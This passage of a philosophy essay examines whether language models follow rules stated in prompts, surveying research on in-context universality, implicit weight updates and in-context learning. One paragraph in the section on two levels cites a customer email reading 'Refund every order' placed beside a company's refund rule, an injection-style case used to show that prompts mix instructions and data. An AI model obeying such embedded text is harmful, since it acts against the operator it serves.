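*In-Context Universal Approximation, Compositional Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, drops that last simplification and uses softmax attention, the usual kind, which gives every position some share of the attention. Its central theorem is that one transformer with fixed weights can approximate a broad class of continuous functions from sequences to sequences, with the prompt specifying which function. The paper also shows that, given prompts for several simple subprograms, the same transformer can execute them one after another as a larger program. An earlier version, *Universality, Composition Generalization, and Algorithm Emulation All In-Context*, by Hu, Chen and colleagues, does this by joining the prompts end to end. Both versions describe the result as support for "prompts as programs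 and fixed-weight Transformers as program interpreters", which is almost the wording of view two.

The result in *DeepThink* (2026) applies only to Lipschitz continuous functions whose inputs stay within a bounded region. Lipschitz continuous means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The transformer also depends on the chosen class of functions, accuracy and maximum number of subprograms, so each combination has its own interpreter, whereas Qiu and colleagues have one for everything. A companion paper, *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), has a similar limit for algorithms. In its "prompt-programmable mode", one frozen network can emulate any algorithm in a finite library chosen beforehand.

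### From constructed weights to trained ones

In all these proofs, mathematicians chose the weights. The proofs show that a transformer can be an interpreter, but not that training on text produces one. Nobody types prompts into these transformers.

Training can at least produce an interpreter for a small language. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, designed MicroPy, a programming language that is simple but can express any computation. They trained a transformer of 59.5 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on randomly generated programs. Given procedure definitions and an expression to evaluate, the network predicts the next small step. Each step either retrieves information, such as what a procedure does, or rewrites an expression, for example by replacing an IF expression with the branch that applies. Separate software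 deletes finished intermediate work to keep the text short.

Xu and colleagues tested the network on human-written programs for tasks such as binary multiplication and solving logic puzzles. It predicted every token correctly in runs of up to 7,552 lines, although no training program had run for more than 128 lines. The test programs had almost no overlap with the training ones, so the network was applying new definitions from its input. This is the best evidence that view two can be true of a trained network. But they trained it only to execute MicroPy, which, unlike English, has a fixed vocabulary and no ambiguity.

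Lewandowski and colleagues tested a version of Meta's Llama 4, which had learned from ordinary text. They used a Lag system, an old model of computation that reads the first symbols in a string, finds the rule that covers them, adds that rule's output to the end and deletes something from the front. Their Lag system has 1,857 rules and simulates a 15-state universal Turing machine. An automated search found a system prompt, an instruction placed before all other text, with which Llama 4 gave the right output for every rule. The model was set to always give the same output for the same input, so getting each rule right once is enough. Simple software that feeds the string through the model piece by piece can then run any program, provided that the string can grow without limit.

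So universality shouldn't be quickly dismissed as a property of imaginary networks. The trouble is that it is very common. Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result from untrained networks with random weights. They trained only two small networks, which translate the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the random network and its outputs back into symbols. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) proves that a random transformer can almost always imitate any transformer in a given class if somebody chooses a suitable embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors before the first layer. The proof requires vectors whose length grows exponentially with the number of layers. Similarly, *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable soft prompt, a series of vectors that need not correspond to any words, can steer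 a random transformer to approximate any function in a certain class.

An untrained network given the rule about zorps outputs gibberish. If view two required only that the weights can run every program in some encoding, the rule would be as much in effect in that network as in a good chat assistant, which is absurd. Liu and colleagues call the embedding a program, but it encodes the weights of the network to be imitated, so it is strange to compare it with a sentence.

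Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not extend what it can compute. They infer that when a model fails to do something computable, the fault lies in principle with the prompt. This is true in the sense that some prompt would work, but that prompt might be a long string of coded symbols that nobody would recognise as a statement of the rule. View two is about a person who writes "refund only orders less than thirty days old", and such a prompt is of little use to that person. The view requires a model that treats this sentence as an instruction to run, and experiments are needed to find out how reliably trained models do so.

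### What no program can supply

A prompt can bring out a model's ability to run every program, as the system prompt did for Llama 4, but it cannot create that ability. Suppose a prompt P appeared to create it. To run any program Q, one would give the model P followed by Q. That is only another input to the same weights, so the model could run every program from the start.

Programmers often build one interpreter on top of another. A Python program runs on the Python interpreter, which is itself a program that runs on the processor. The processor's circuits work without further instructions on how to run. Douglas Hofstadter makes the same observation about brains in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), writing that as physical objects they "run without being told how to run". The chain of programs therefore ends in something that is not a program.

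So the Carroll regress still applies to the interpreter. Achilles keeps making the program longer, but nothing is running it. The network that Xu and colleagues trained has the same division between program and interpreter. Its input defines each procedure and contains expressions that use IF, but the network learned how to rewrite those expressions in training. A defender of view one is right that some rules have to be in the weights before any prompt arrives, though which ones is a separate matter. But the rule about zorps still has an effect, just as the bank's software does even though it runs on circuits.

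### One text at two levels

Prolog, a programming language from the 1970s, makes the comparison with Tam exact, because its programs consist of facts and rules:

```
dax(X) :- zorp(X), blick(X).
zorp(tam).
blick(tam).
```

The first line means that anything is dax if it is a zorp and is blick. When asked whether Tam is dax, a Prolog system searches for a line whose left side fits the question, replaces X with "tam", and looks for lines that satisfy the two conditions. It finds both and answers yes. The system has performed the schematic substitution and the detachment that the question requires, using a procedure that the three lines do not contain.

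The first line can accurately be called either a premise or an operative rule, because the two descriptions concern different levels of the same machine. Within the Prolog system, it is one of three entries in a database, and the system's own procedure does all the inferring. For the programmer, it is the rule that takes Tam from zorp and blick to dax. Chater and Oaksford, discussing neural network models of the mind, use Prolog to illustrate this independence of levels, since one can understand what a Prolog program does without knowing about the layers of software or the hardware beneath it. They take the existence of universal machines to show that hardware places almost no limit on which programs can run above it.

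According to the two-levels reply to the regress, a rule in a prompt can be a premise at one level and an operative rule at another. At the level of the weights, learned operations process the sentence about zorps as input, so it is a premise. At the level of the prompt, the sentence governs the step from the facts about Tam to the answer, so it is an operative rule. The Tortoise's demand for one more rule concerns the level of the weights, so it doesn't affect which rules are operative at the level of the prompt.

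The reply also raises a problem for Nava's definition, under which a beginner who works from a statement of the knight's move is not yet using the knight rule. A computer always works from its program. It reads the bank's rule from memory for every withdrawal, and it loses the rule if somebody deletes it. By Nava's standard, then, no computer ever uses a rule from its software. A defender of view one may accept this and say that a computer's only rules are in its circuits, but that defines "rule" as whatever is built in, which makes the claim that prompted rules are not operative true by definition.

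An ordinary prompt, however, doesn't separate instructions from data the way a program does. A processor treats whatever its program counter points to as an instruction, and Giannou and colleagues set aside a region of the input for commands. If a company's prompt contains a refund rule and a customer's email with the sentence "Refund every order", both sentences reach the model as tokens, and the model has to treat the first as a rule and the second as something a customer wrote. The weights therefore have to determine whether each sentence in the prompt acts as a rule, based on its wording and position.

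The more serious worry is that talk of two levels may only restate the disagreement. Under the argument for view one, the rule could already be described either as a premise or as licensing the conclusion. Almost anything can also be described as running a program. A falling stone could count as computing the distance it has fallen, but nobody thinks it consults a formula, so a program-level description has to do more than fit the results.

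In Prolog, an engineer can find the rule in memory, watch the system retrieve it and put "tam" in place of X, and predict what editing either condition will do. The same is true of the transformers that Giannou and Qiu and their colleagues constructed, since they designed the retrieval themselves. For these machines, the two-levels reply works, and the written rule operates as fully as any rule in a computer program.

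In a model that learned from text, nobody designed the retrieval, so the reply only identifies what would settle the matter, which is whether the network finds the zorp rule, applies it to Tam and uses the result to answer "yes". If it does, the rule is operative. If it reaches "yes" another way, describing it as running the prompt may still predict many of its answers, but will fail where that other process and the rule give different answers.

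## View three: the prompt acts as a temporary change to the weights

A company that wants its chat assistant to answer in French can write "Answer in French" at the top of every prompt, or it can train the model further until it answers in French without the instruction. Customers might notice no difference, but views one and two treat the two cases as different in kind. On those views, the prompted rule is text that the weights process, either as a premise or as a program, while the trained rule is in the weights.

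On view three, a prompt has the same effect as a change to the weights that lasts only as long as the prompt, so rules in a prompt and rules in the weights do not differ in kind. Researchers had suggested similar ideas for several years before *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gave an exact formula for the change.

### Turning a context into a weight change

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, or MLP, that processes each position separately. Within a block, the rest of the prompt can therefore affect what the MLP computes at a given position only through the vector that attention produces there.

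Call the token at that position x and the text before it C, for context. A(C,x) is the attention layer's output with the context, and A(x) is what the output would be without it. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a table of weights, W. Each number in the result comes from one row of the table, by multiplying the row's entries with the vector's entries and adding up. Dherin and colleagues look for a change to the table, M, that would give the same result without the context:

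> (W + M) A(x) = W A(C,x)

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves a condition on M alone:

> M A(x) = W (A(C,x) − A(x))

Many tables meet this condition, and Dherin and colleagues pick the smallest, the one whose squared entries have the lowest sum. It is easiest to find one row at a time. The product of each row with A(x) has to equal a particular number, taken from the right-hand side. The shortest row that achieves this points along A(x), since any part at right angles to A(x) would make the row longer without affecting the product. Each row is therefore A(x) times the required number, divided by the squared length of A(x). Put together, the rows give the formula:

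> M = W (A(C,x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Here ‖A(x)‖² is the squared length of A(x), which must not be zero, and the raised T means the vector is written as a row. All the rows of M are multiples of one row, so M has *rank one*, which makes it the simplest kind of nonzero change to a table. The first multiplication in the MLP produces the same numbers as it would have with the context, so everything after it runs exactly the same.

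For example, let W be the table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C,x) = (1, 2), so the context adds (0, 2). The squared length of (1, 0) is 1, so M has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and W + M has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). Multiplying (1, 0) by W + M gives (1, 2), the same vector that the context produced.

### What the change does to other queries

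The token that the model is working on is the *query*. Suppose a second query's attention output without the context is (0, 1). The new table leaves (0, 1) unchanged. If the context would have moved it to (3, 1), the changed weights lose that effect. Dherin and colleagues prove that, in general, the smallest update has no effect on any vector at right angles to A(x).

This restraint comes from choosing the smallest update, so we shouldn't read much into it. The table with rows (0, 0) and (2, 2) reproduces the context's effect on the first query just as exactly, but it moves the second query to (0, 3). Dherin and colleagues describe the whole family of rank-one alternatives. They all have the same effect on the first query, so the model's behaviour on that query can't favour one over another.

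One table works for both queries here. The change with rows (0, 3) and (2, 0) adds (0, 2) to the first and (3, 0) to the second, as the context does. But this table must also add (3, 2) to a third query whose output is (1, 1), because (1, 1) is the sum of the other two vectors. The attention layer doesn't have this constraint, so the context might add (5, 0) to the third query, or nothing. In general, then, each query needs its own update. The weight change that replaces the prompt at the end of "Is Tam dax?" differs from the one needed at the end of "Is Lom dax?", although both questions fall under the same rule about zorps.

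### From one block to a working model

Real blocks also carry the attention output around the MLP and add it back in afterwards, so changing the MLP's weights alone is not enough. Dherin and colleagues also add a second vector to the block's output, and apply both changes layer by layer. They checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained to predict linear functions. Its blocks produced the same outputs, to about a millionth, with the context as with changed weights and no context.

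Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, objected that the original analysis covered only the last token and the first block, and that its blocks were connected slightly differently from those in standard models. They extended the formula to cover every position and block, as well as the usual rescaling of vectors between layers, and found that it matched a five-layer network very closely. In their version, too, each position in the text has its own update.

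Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, covered the designs behind Gemma, Llama, Falcon and several other families of language models. In one test, they gave Gemma 3, a small model from Google, a prompt asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. Before each new token, they recomputed the weights to include the effect of the prompt and the forecast so far. The changed model, without any earlier text as input, produced the same tokens as the original model with the whole prompt. With less precise arithmetic, 87.5% of tokens matched, until they switched to a more stable form of the update.

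### Why the location of a rule might not matter

View one depends on a contrast between rules in the weights, which operate, and sentences in a prompt, which are only premises. The formula gives us a reason to question this contrast. It also works for part of a context, so we can remove only the zorp rule from the prompt and keep the two facts about Tam. M then stands for what the rule contributes at the token where the model answers.

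Suppose one model reads the zorp rule in its prompt, and another does not have the sentence but has M added to its weights. The two do identical arithmetic from the MLP's first multiplication onwards. If the second model has the rule built in, it seems arbitrary to say that the first merely has it as a premise, since the difference is whether we write W A(C,x) or (W + M) A(x).

This would also answer the Tortoise's objection. If reading line C had changed how the Tortoise inferred, Achilles would not have needed D. On view three, a prompt changes a model in this way. The sentence about zorps temporarily turns the model into one that infers "dax" from "zorp" and "blick", so the model does not have to apply the sentence as a separate step.

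Dherin and colleagues make only part of this argument. They prove that running a model with a context gives the same output as "a different computation that is never performed on the hardware", which is why they call the weight update *implicit*. They also argue that this may help to explain in-context learning, in which the prompt changes a model's behaviour while the weights stay the same. The claim that a prompted rule is therefore as operative as a rule in the weights is a philosophical addition. It assumes that two systems which produce the same output in the same circumstances follow the same rules. Defenders of the conformity account may accept that assumption, but defenders of the guidance account will not, because guidance concerns how the output comes about.

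### An update for every prompt and every network

A tailwind lets a cyclist go as fast as a stronger cyclist would in still air. We could calculate how much stronger at each moment, but the wind has not made the cyclist any stronger. Similarly, the implicit update is the change in weights that would produce the same output without the context, though the weights have not changed. Calculating it requires A(x), the output that attention would have given without the context, and a model that is reading the context never computes A(x). Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare the implicit update to the counterfactual interventions that researchers use to isolate one cause among several.

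That does not refute view three, since a description can be useful without matching a physical part. A more serious objection is that the formula requires so little. According to the paper, it holds for any prompt and any values of the weights, "including initialization", meaning the random numbers a network has before training. So even if an untrained network outputs gibberish after the zorp rule, some weight change would reproduce that gibberish exactly.

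The same is true when a trained model disobeys. If the prompt contains "Answer in French" and the model answers in English, the formula gives an update that reproduces the English answer, just as it would have given one for a French answer. An update of zero would show that the instruction had no influence on that token. Any other update shows only that the instruction had some influence, and a spelling mistake or a photograph could also produce one (Goldwaser and colleagues confirmed that the method works for images). The identity therefore can't be used to distinguish a rule that the model obeyed from one that it ignored or misread.

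The formula also doesn't distinguish a rule from a premise. If we removed "Tam is blick" instead of the zorp rule, the formula would turn that fact into a weight change too. If having an equivalent weight change made a sentence an operative rule, every sentence in the prompt with any effect would be one. The argument also assumes that whatever is in the weights operates as a rule, which is doubtful because weights store facts as well, such as the capital of France. Dherin and colleagues point out that other researchers alter such facts with rank-one changes very similar to their own.

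Finally, a defender of view one can accept the whole theorem, because the update still needs an interpreter. W appears in the formula for M, and the attention layer's own trained weights produce the shift from A(x) to A(C,x). If those weights cannot derive the right answer from the zorp rule and the facts, the shift will be wrong, and the update will reproduce the wrong answer.

Only a negative point remains, which is that a sentence is not a premise just because it is in the prompt and not in the weights. To establish more than this, a defender of view three needs a fact about trained models that is not automatically true of every network. Researchers have looked for two such facts: that a model learns from its prompt by the same method used to train its weights, and that a single weight change can replace a prompt for many queries.

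### Learning from examples by gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. The training program measures the error on some examples, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce it, and takes a small step that way, with the size set by the learning rate. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) found that attention can do the same arithmetic without changing any weights.

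Suppose a prompt gives two examples of an unstated rule, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and asks for the answer to 5. A learner with a single weight w predicts w times the input, and starts with w = 0. For each example, multiply the input by the error in the prediction, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 6 = 12. The average is 7.5. With a learning rate of 0.4, one step of gradient descent makes w equal to 3, and the prediction for 5 is 15. (The learning rate here is one that makes a single step land on the right rule. Usually a step only gets closer.)

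Linear attention gets 15 without computing w. It multiplies the query, 5, by each example's input to get scores of 5 and 10, then multiplies each example's answer by its score and adds the results: 5 × 3 + 10 × 6 = 75. Multiplying by 0.2, the learning rate divided by the number of examples, gives 15. This is the same calculation in a different order. Linear attention skips softmax, the step in ordinary attention that turns the scores into shares adding up to one.

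Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of linear attention can perform a step of gradient descent on any linear regression problem. They then trained small networks of these layers on randomly generated problems. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand, apart from differences in scale that cancel out. They expected this to explain only a limited part of what happens in larger models.

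Linear attention is the best case for view three because the weight change can be real. Before any query arrives, a program could multiply each example's input by its answer, add the products, and scale the total by 0.2 to get 3. It could then delete both examples and multiply every later query by 3. The 3 is a temporary weight that holds the rule "multiply by three". Dherin and colleagues derive the general version, in which a context adds up to one table that does not depend on the query. But with softmax, each example's share of the attention depends on the query and on all the other examples, so a standard model cannot in general add up its prompt in advance.

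Dherin and colleagues also show that, in the linear case and with suitable weights, their implicit update is exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. They describe the general case as a kind of gradient descent too, with each new token as a step. This is weaker support than it sounds because, as they explain, any series of changes counts as gradient descent if the measure of error can change at every step. They found better evidence by fine-tuning the MLP of a small regression model on the examples in its prompt. The fine-tuning and the implicit updates reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. This match wasn't guaranteed, but the model had only one layer and was trained on the same type of problem used in the test.

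Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results like these show what a transformer could do, not what language models actually do. The networks in the earlier studies were trained only on rows of examples, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text. The hand-built weights are also almost all zeros, unlike those of Meta's LLaMA.

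Shen and colleagues add a behavioural argument. Gradient descent that averages over a set of examples gives the same result in any order, but the order of examples in a prompt affects the answer. They put eight news classification examples into ten different orders and gave them to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Its output probabilities varied more across orders when the examples were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them, even with fine-tuning methods that are somewhat sensitive to order. The ten most likely next tokens also differed more between fine-tuned and prompted versions than between two prompted versions with the examples in different orders. They admit that they could not check every subset of the weights on which the model might be running gradient descent internally, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

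Their result does not contradict the identity, because the two define equivalence differently. Shen and colleagues require one set of changed weights to reproduce the prompted model's answers to every query. Dherin and colleagues allow a new set for each query, which reflects the order of the examples because it is calculated from A(C,x). Equivalence with a single set of weights is more interesting but harder to establish. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) still describes it as unclear whether findings from simplified settings carry over to standard transformers, partly because a network that could express an algorithm may not learn it. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, relate prompts that contain scored attempts at a task to a method of reinforcement learning, but this correspondence is also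 exact only under simplifying conditions.

Even a complete success here would not explain the zorp rule. Gradient descent reduces error on examples with right answers, and the prompt about Tam contains no such examples. Shen and colleagues make a related point about phrases such as "Think step by step", which improve a model's answers although they contain nothing to learn from.

### One patch for many queries

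If the weight changes for different queries were similar, one fixed change might replace the prompt for all of them. Checking whether it can would be a good test of view three, because a general rule should make the same contribution wherever it applies. Dherin and colleagues call such a fixed change a *thought patch*. They compute the update for each of several sample queries, then find the one table that fits them all with the least squared error. For the three queries in the example above, that table would usually be a compromise.

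They tried this on a one-layer model doing linear regression, with between one and 100 sample queries. With few samples, the patch worked on those queries but poorly on new ones, and the gap narrowed as the number of samples grew. The result is encouraging, but the problem was very simple.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, moved to a real language model, the version of Gemma 3 with about a billion weights. They built patches for instructions such as "Sum the numbers:" from ten worked cases. With the patch and no instruction, the model added new sets of three single-digit numbers correctly every time, as it did with the instruction. Another patch replaced an instruction to rewrite toxic comments politely, and about 6% of the outputs were toxic, much the same as with the instruction. These results are the best evidence for view three, because a written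 instruction became a lasting change to the weights that worked on new cases.

The patches did less well when they had to carry information. Accuracy at naming a country's capital fell from 79% with the instruction to 48% with the patch. Mazzawi and colleagues also built patches from made-up dictionaries, lists of keys and values that the model could not have known. The patch for a 32-entry dictionary gave the right value 91% of the time when the question used a phrasing they had built the patch from, but 43% of the time with other phrasings. They attribute the drop to overfitting, and better tuning might reduce it.

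Gemma could already add, so the patch for addition only had to select an ability that the weights contained. The rule about zorps is closer to a dictionary entry, because it connects words that had no connection before. A model with the rule in its prompt should be able to use it to answer "Is Tam dax?", "Can we call Tam dax?" and "Name something that is dax". A patch that works only for the first question has stored an answer to that particular wording.

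A more recent comparison is less favourable to fixed patches. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave a small model sixteen examples of tasks such as forming the past tense or adding seven. The model scored 89% on average with the examples in the prompt, but 13% with a fixed rank-one update based on the formula of Dherin and colleagues. Skianis and Likas warn that their implementation may understate how well the method works. The restriction to rank one does not seem to explain the low score, since a rank-one change they found by ordinary training scored 88%.

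They also had frontier AI models edit the small model's weights directly. Most of these editors wrote in a task vector, a pattern of activity that carries a task, and their edits scored about as well as examples in the prompt. But the edits depended on the exact wording of the test. When the test was reworded as a question and answer, the edits by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 13%, while the model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%. Telling an editor that several wordings would count helped with those wordings, but on five others its edits scored 21%, against 80% for examples in the prompt. Those examples were written in the new wording, so some of the gap reflects the prompt's help with the format.

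*PatchKV* (2026) uses formula-based patches in a more modest role. A running model normally stores intermediate results for every token of its prompt, which takes a lot of memory for long prompts. *PatchKV* compresses this store and uses a weight patch to make up for some of what the compression loses, so the patched model still uses the compressed store when it runs.

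## View four: the model associates and follows no rule

On view four, a model follows no rule when it answers "yes" about Tam. Training has linked some patterns of words to others, and a prompt about zorps activates the links that lead to "yes", much as the word "Paris" can make someone think of France. On the first three views, the model does follow a rule, which is in the weights, in the prompt or in a temporary mixture of the two, depending on the view.

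People also associate ideas, and their associations often lead to the same thoughts that reasoning would. Defenders of view four therefore have to explain how association differs from inference, and then show that language models only associate.

### What makes a step an inference

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, imagine someone who eats a banana every morning and thinks about breakfast every evening. After a while, the thought "I will eat a banana tomorrow" brings to mind "I will eat something yellow tomorrow". The second thought is a sensible conclusion from the first, but only habit connects them now. Habit could also connect unrelated thoughts, such as one about the American president and one about the sun exploding.

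Inference differs from association in two ways. It follows logical rules, which depend on the structure of thoughts, not their content, so modus ponens works the same for rain and wet streets as for made-up things like zorps. Inference also responds to evidence. If you learned that bananas are really red, you would stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. But if you associate the president with the sun, learning that they are unrelated would not break that association.

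A fast, unconscious mental step can still be logical. In an experiment that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, people read "if p then q" and then saw p for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images. This sped up their response to q. People who saw q in the same way did not respond faster to p, although the sentence had mentioned both. So answering in a single forward pass does not show that a model only associates.

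On their account, a step from one thought to another is an inference if both thoughts have a sentence-like structure, a rule built into the system's architecture leads from the structure of the first to the structure of the second, and nothing else causes the step. They require the basic rules to be built in because this avoids the Carroll regress.

A rule is built in if the system always makes the step the rule calls for, except when something interferes, such as a shortage of memory or a head injury. This requires more than a disposition to make the step, because an association could also lead someone from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q".

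They also discuss someone who infers that apples are coloured because they are red. They argue that this is an inference only if the person uses the thought "if something is red, it is coloured". That thought is a premise, and the built-in rule is modus ponens. The zorp rule would work the same way. So if a model has modus ponens built in, this account supports view one, and view four is true only if the model has no such rule.

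In machine learning, "architecture" usually means a network's design before training, which contains no modus ponens. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a built-in rule by what the system would do without interference, so training could in principle produce one. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers lack variable binding, the ability to keep track of what X stands for in a rule about any X. Evidence from circuits inside trained models bears more directly on whether transformers have this ability. Gottlieb and colleagues rely on the other difference, responsiveness to evidence.

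### Four ways to change a model

They use that difference as a test. If conditioning can directly change a step from one thought to another, but reasons cannot, the step is probably an association. In an example they borrow, someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, later feels sick at its smell, even after learning that poison on that one portion caused the vomiting.

Conditioning can undo an association by extinction or counterconditioning. In extinction, a dog that salivates at the sound of a bell stops doing so after hearing it many times without getting food. In counterconditioning, the old response acquires an opposite value, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. The change has to be direct because brain damage, for example, would disrupt inferences and associations alike.

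Gottlieb and colleagues then consider four ways to change a trained model:

- *Further training on text.* Imagine a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that it always continues "sleep" with "furiously". After training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it continues with "peacefully". They count this as extinction.
- *Fine-tuning on human ratings.* A model that tells users "that's a stupid question" gets low scores until it stops. They count this as counterconditioning.
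- *Changing settings.* Raising the temperature makes the software choose unlikely tokens more often. This affects every step at once, so it is not a direct change to any of them.
- *Chatting.* A user writes something in the prompt, and the model responds differently.

The first two resemble conditioning, but that does not show that they produce only associations. Children learn long division through much repetition and correction, and they end up with a procedure. Gradient descent trained the small network to run MicroPy programs, and the network could then apply procedure definitions it had never seen. The argument therefore depends on chatting. If giving a model reasons in a prompt can change its steps, the model is not purely associative by this test.

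### Can a prompt give a model a reason?

Suppose a prompt describes a planet where bananas are red and asks what colour a ripe banana is there. A capable model answers "red" straight away. If we delete the description, the model answers "yellow" again. Extinction takes many trials, and deleting a sentence does not reverse it. The model seems to behave much more like the person who learns about the prank.

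Gottlieb and colleagues accept that chatting is the hardest case for their view. They consider a prompt that gives the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7 and asks for the number that goes with 4. They grant that a model answering 9 seems to be learning, and not in a very associative way, but they deny that the prompt has changed the model *rationally*.

They first point out that the weights are frozen during a chat, so it is a little forced to speak of changing the model. That depends on what we mean by "the model", since a run of the network that has read about red bananas differs from one that has not, even with the same weights. Gottlieb and colleagues raise the difference between a model and its instances in a footnote and hope that their argument doesn't depend on it. The difference matters here because the prompt changes only the instance.

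Gottlieb and colleagues' main argument is that a prompt cannot supply a model's reasons. The fact that vegetables are healthy is a reason to eat them, but it is your reason only if it is what moves you, and not, say, a wish to please your parents. On the leading accounts, something can move you in this way only if you believe it. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights. A prompt does not change the weights, so they conclude that the model cannot come to believe what is in the prompt.

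The argument that frozen weights rule out beliefs seems hasty. Its own definition of a thought includes judgements made at a particular moment as well as standing beliefs, and only standing beliefs need long-term storage. Someone with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes but can still draw conclusions during it. Similarly, the activations in a forward pass could hold a judgement that lasts as long as the prompt. *Stories in Space* (2026) uses the word "belief" in roughly this way, treating in-context learning as a path through a space of beliefs while the weights stay the same, though this usage does not prove that models have beliefs. Having beliefs would not require consciousness, about which *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) recommends more caution than about knowledge, beliefs and desires.

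Finally, they consider whether a prompt might work rationally by directing a model's attention. They reply that attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it, as when a prejudiced employer infers which parts of a CV to read. We would therefore need to know whether the model infers before we could call its attention rational. This is a fair point, but it leaves their own argument incomplete. They need to show that prompting is not a rational way of changing a model, and this reply supports only the weaker claim that we cannot tell. At the end they allow that chatting with a model may leave the evidence unchanged.

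The speed of the change does not prove that the model infers. Reading "river" before "bank" immediately changes what you think of, without any reasoning. A defender of view four can say that a prompt only determines which associations become active, without altering any of them. On this account, the model already had the associations that lead to "yes", and the zorp rule activated them.

### An argument that models do not think

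Some philosophers go further and deny that models have thoughts to associate. Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* that thinkers are by nature rational. If ChatGPT thought, they argue, it would not be rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence, so they conclude that it does not think.

As Gottlieb and colleagues explain the argument, a rational thinker's inferences are mostly correct, meaning that the premises support the conclusions. ChatGPT's premises would be about which words tend to follow which, and patterns among English words do not support conclusions about the world. Its inferences might be correct if its conclusions were also about words.

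Gottlieb and colleagues hold that models are *arational*, because associations are neither good nor bad inferences. An irrational model would still be thinking, because it would be making bad inferences. They reject the claim that a thinker must be rational, since a maths teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a pupil's homework does not conclude that the pupil made no inference.

Stoljar and Zhang's complaint also seems to matter less for the prompt about Tam than for a question about the real world. "Zorp", "blick" and "dax" refer to nothing, so there are no facts about zorps for the model to miss. Modus ponens depends only on the form of the premises. A model that correctly worked out which sentence follows from which would have done everything the question requires, even if it knew nothing else.

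### A rule as evidence about the text

A more precise version of view four comes from probability theory, where "conditioning" means working out how probable something is given something else, not learning by association as in psychology. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a model uses the prompt as evidence about what kind of document it comes from, and predicts the next word accordingly.

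Their example is a prompt that contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gives the highest probability to "Polish". They call whatever the sentences in a document have in common its *concept*. For a finite number of concepts, their formula is:

> p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

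Suppose that there are only two kinds of document, lists of nationalities and lists of occupations, that occupation lists are nine times as common, and that each example in the prompt is ten times as likely to appear in a nationality list as in an occupation list. The first example raises the odds of a nationality list from 1:9 to 10:9, and the second raises them to 100:9, a probability of about 92%. If "Polish" has a 50% chance of coming next in a nationality list and no chance in an occupation list, its overall probability is about 46%. The examples have changed the model's estimate of the kind of document without teaching it anything new about Marie Curie.

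Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such predictions approach the best possible as the number of examples grows. The examples have to point to the right concept strongly enough to outweigh the misleading effect of the prompt's odd format (an ordinary biography does not jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi"). They also trained small networks on artificial documents. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on a concept running through each training document.

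Xie and colleagues studied examples, not stated rules, but we can extend their idea to rules. "Every zorp that is blick is dax" is the kind of sentence that appears in logic exercises, where the answers are usually right, so reading it makes "yes" more probable after the question about Tam. On this reading, the zorp rule is evidence about the rest of the text, and the model does not follow it as a rule.

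It is hard to say which concept the model has picked out. Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's concept is among those that generated the training documents. Since zorps do not exist, the concept can hardly be about them and would have to be something like "text that draws the right conclusions from whatever rules it states". After identifying that concept, the model still has to work out which answer is right here, and this requires the schematic substitution and the detachment, or something with the same effect. The theory may explain why a model treats the sentence as a rule to apply, but it does not explain how the model applies it, so it is compatible with views one and two.

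The best evidence that real models do something like this comes from Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models long strings made up of two or three different letters. The strings came from 40 artificial processes, which move between hidden states and produce letters with probabilities that depend on the state. The best way to predict the next letter is to keep track of how probable each hidden state is. Balcells and colleagues designed 30 of the processes, so those are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

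Most of the improvement in the models' predictions came in the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, a linear calculation could recover the probabilities of the hidden states from the activations. The best fit for each process was between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Replacing this information with unrelated values made the predictions much worse, so the models were using it. Even so, their predictions were typically only about as accurate as predictions based on the last few letters.

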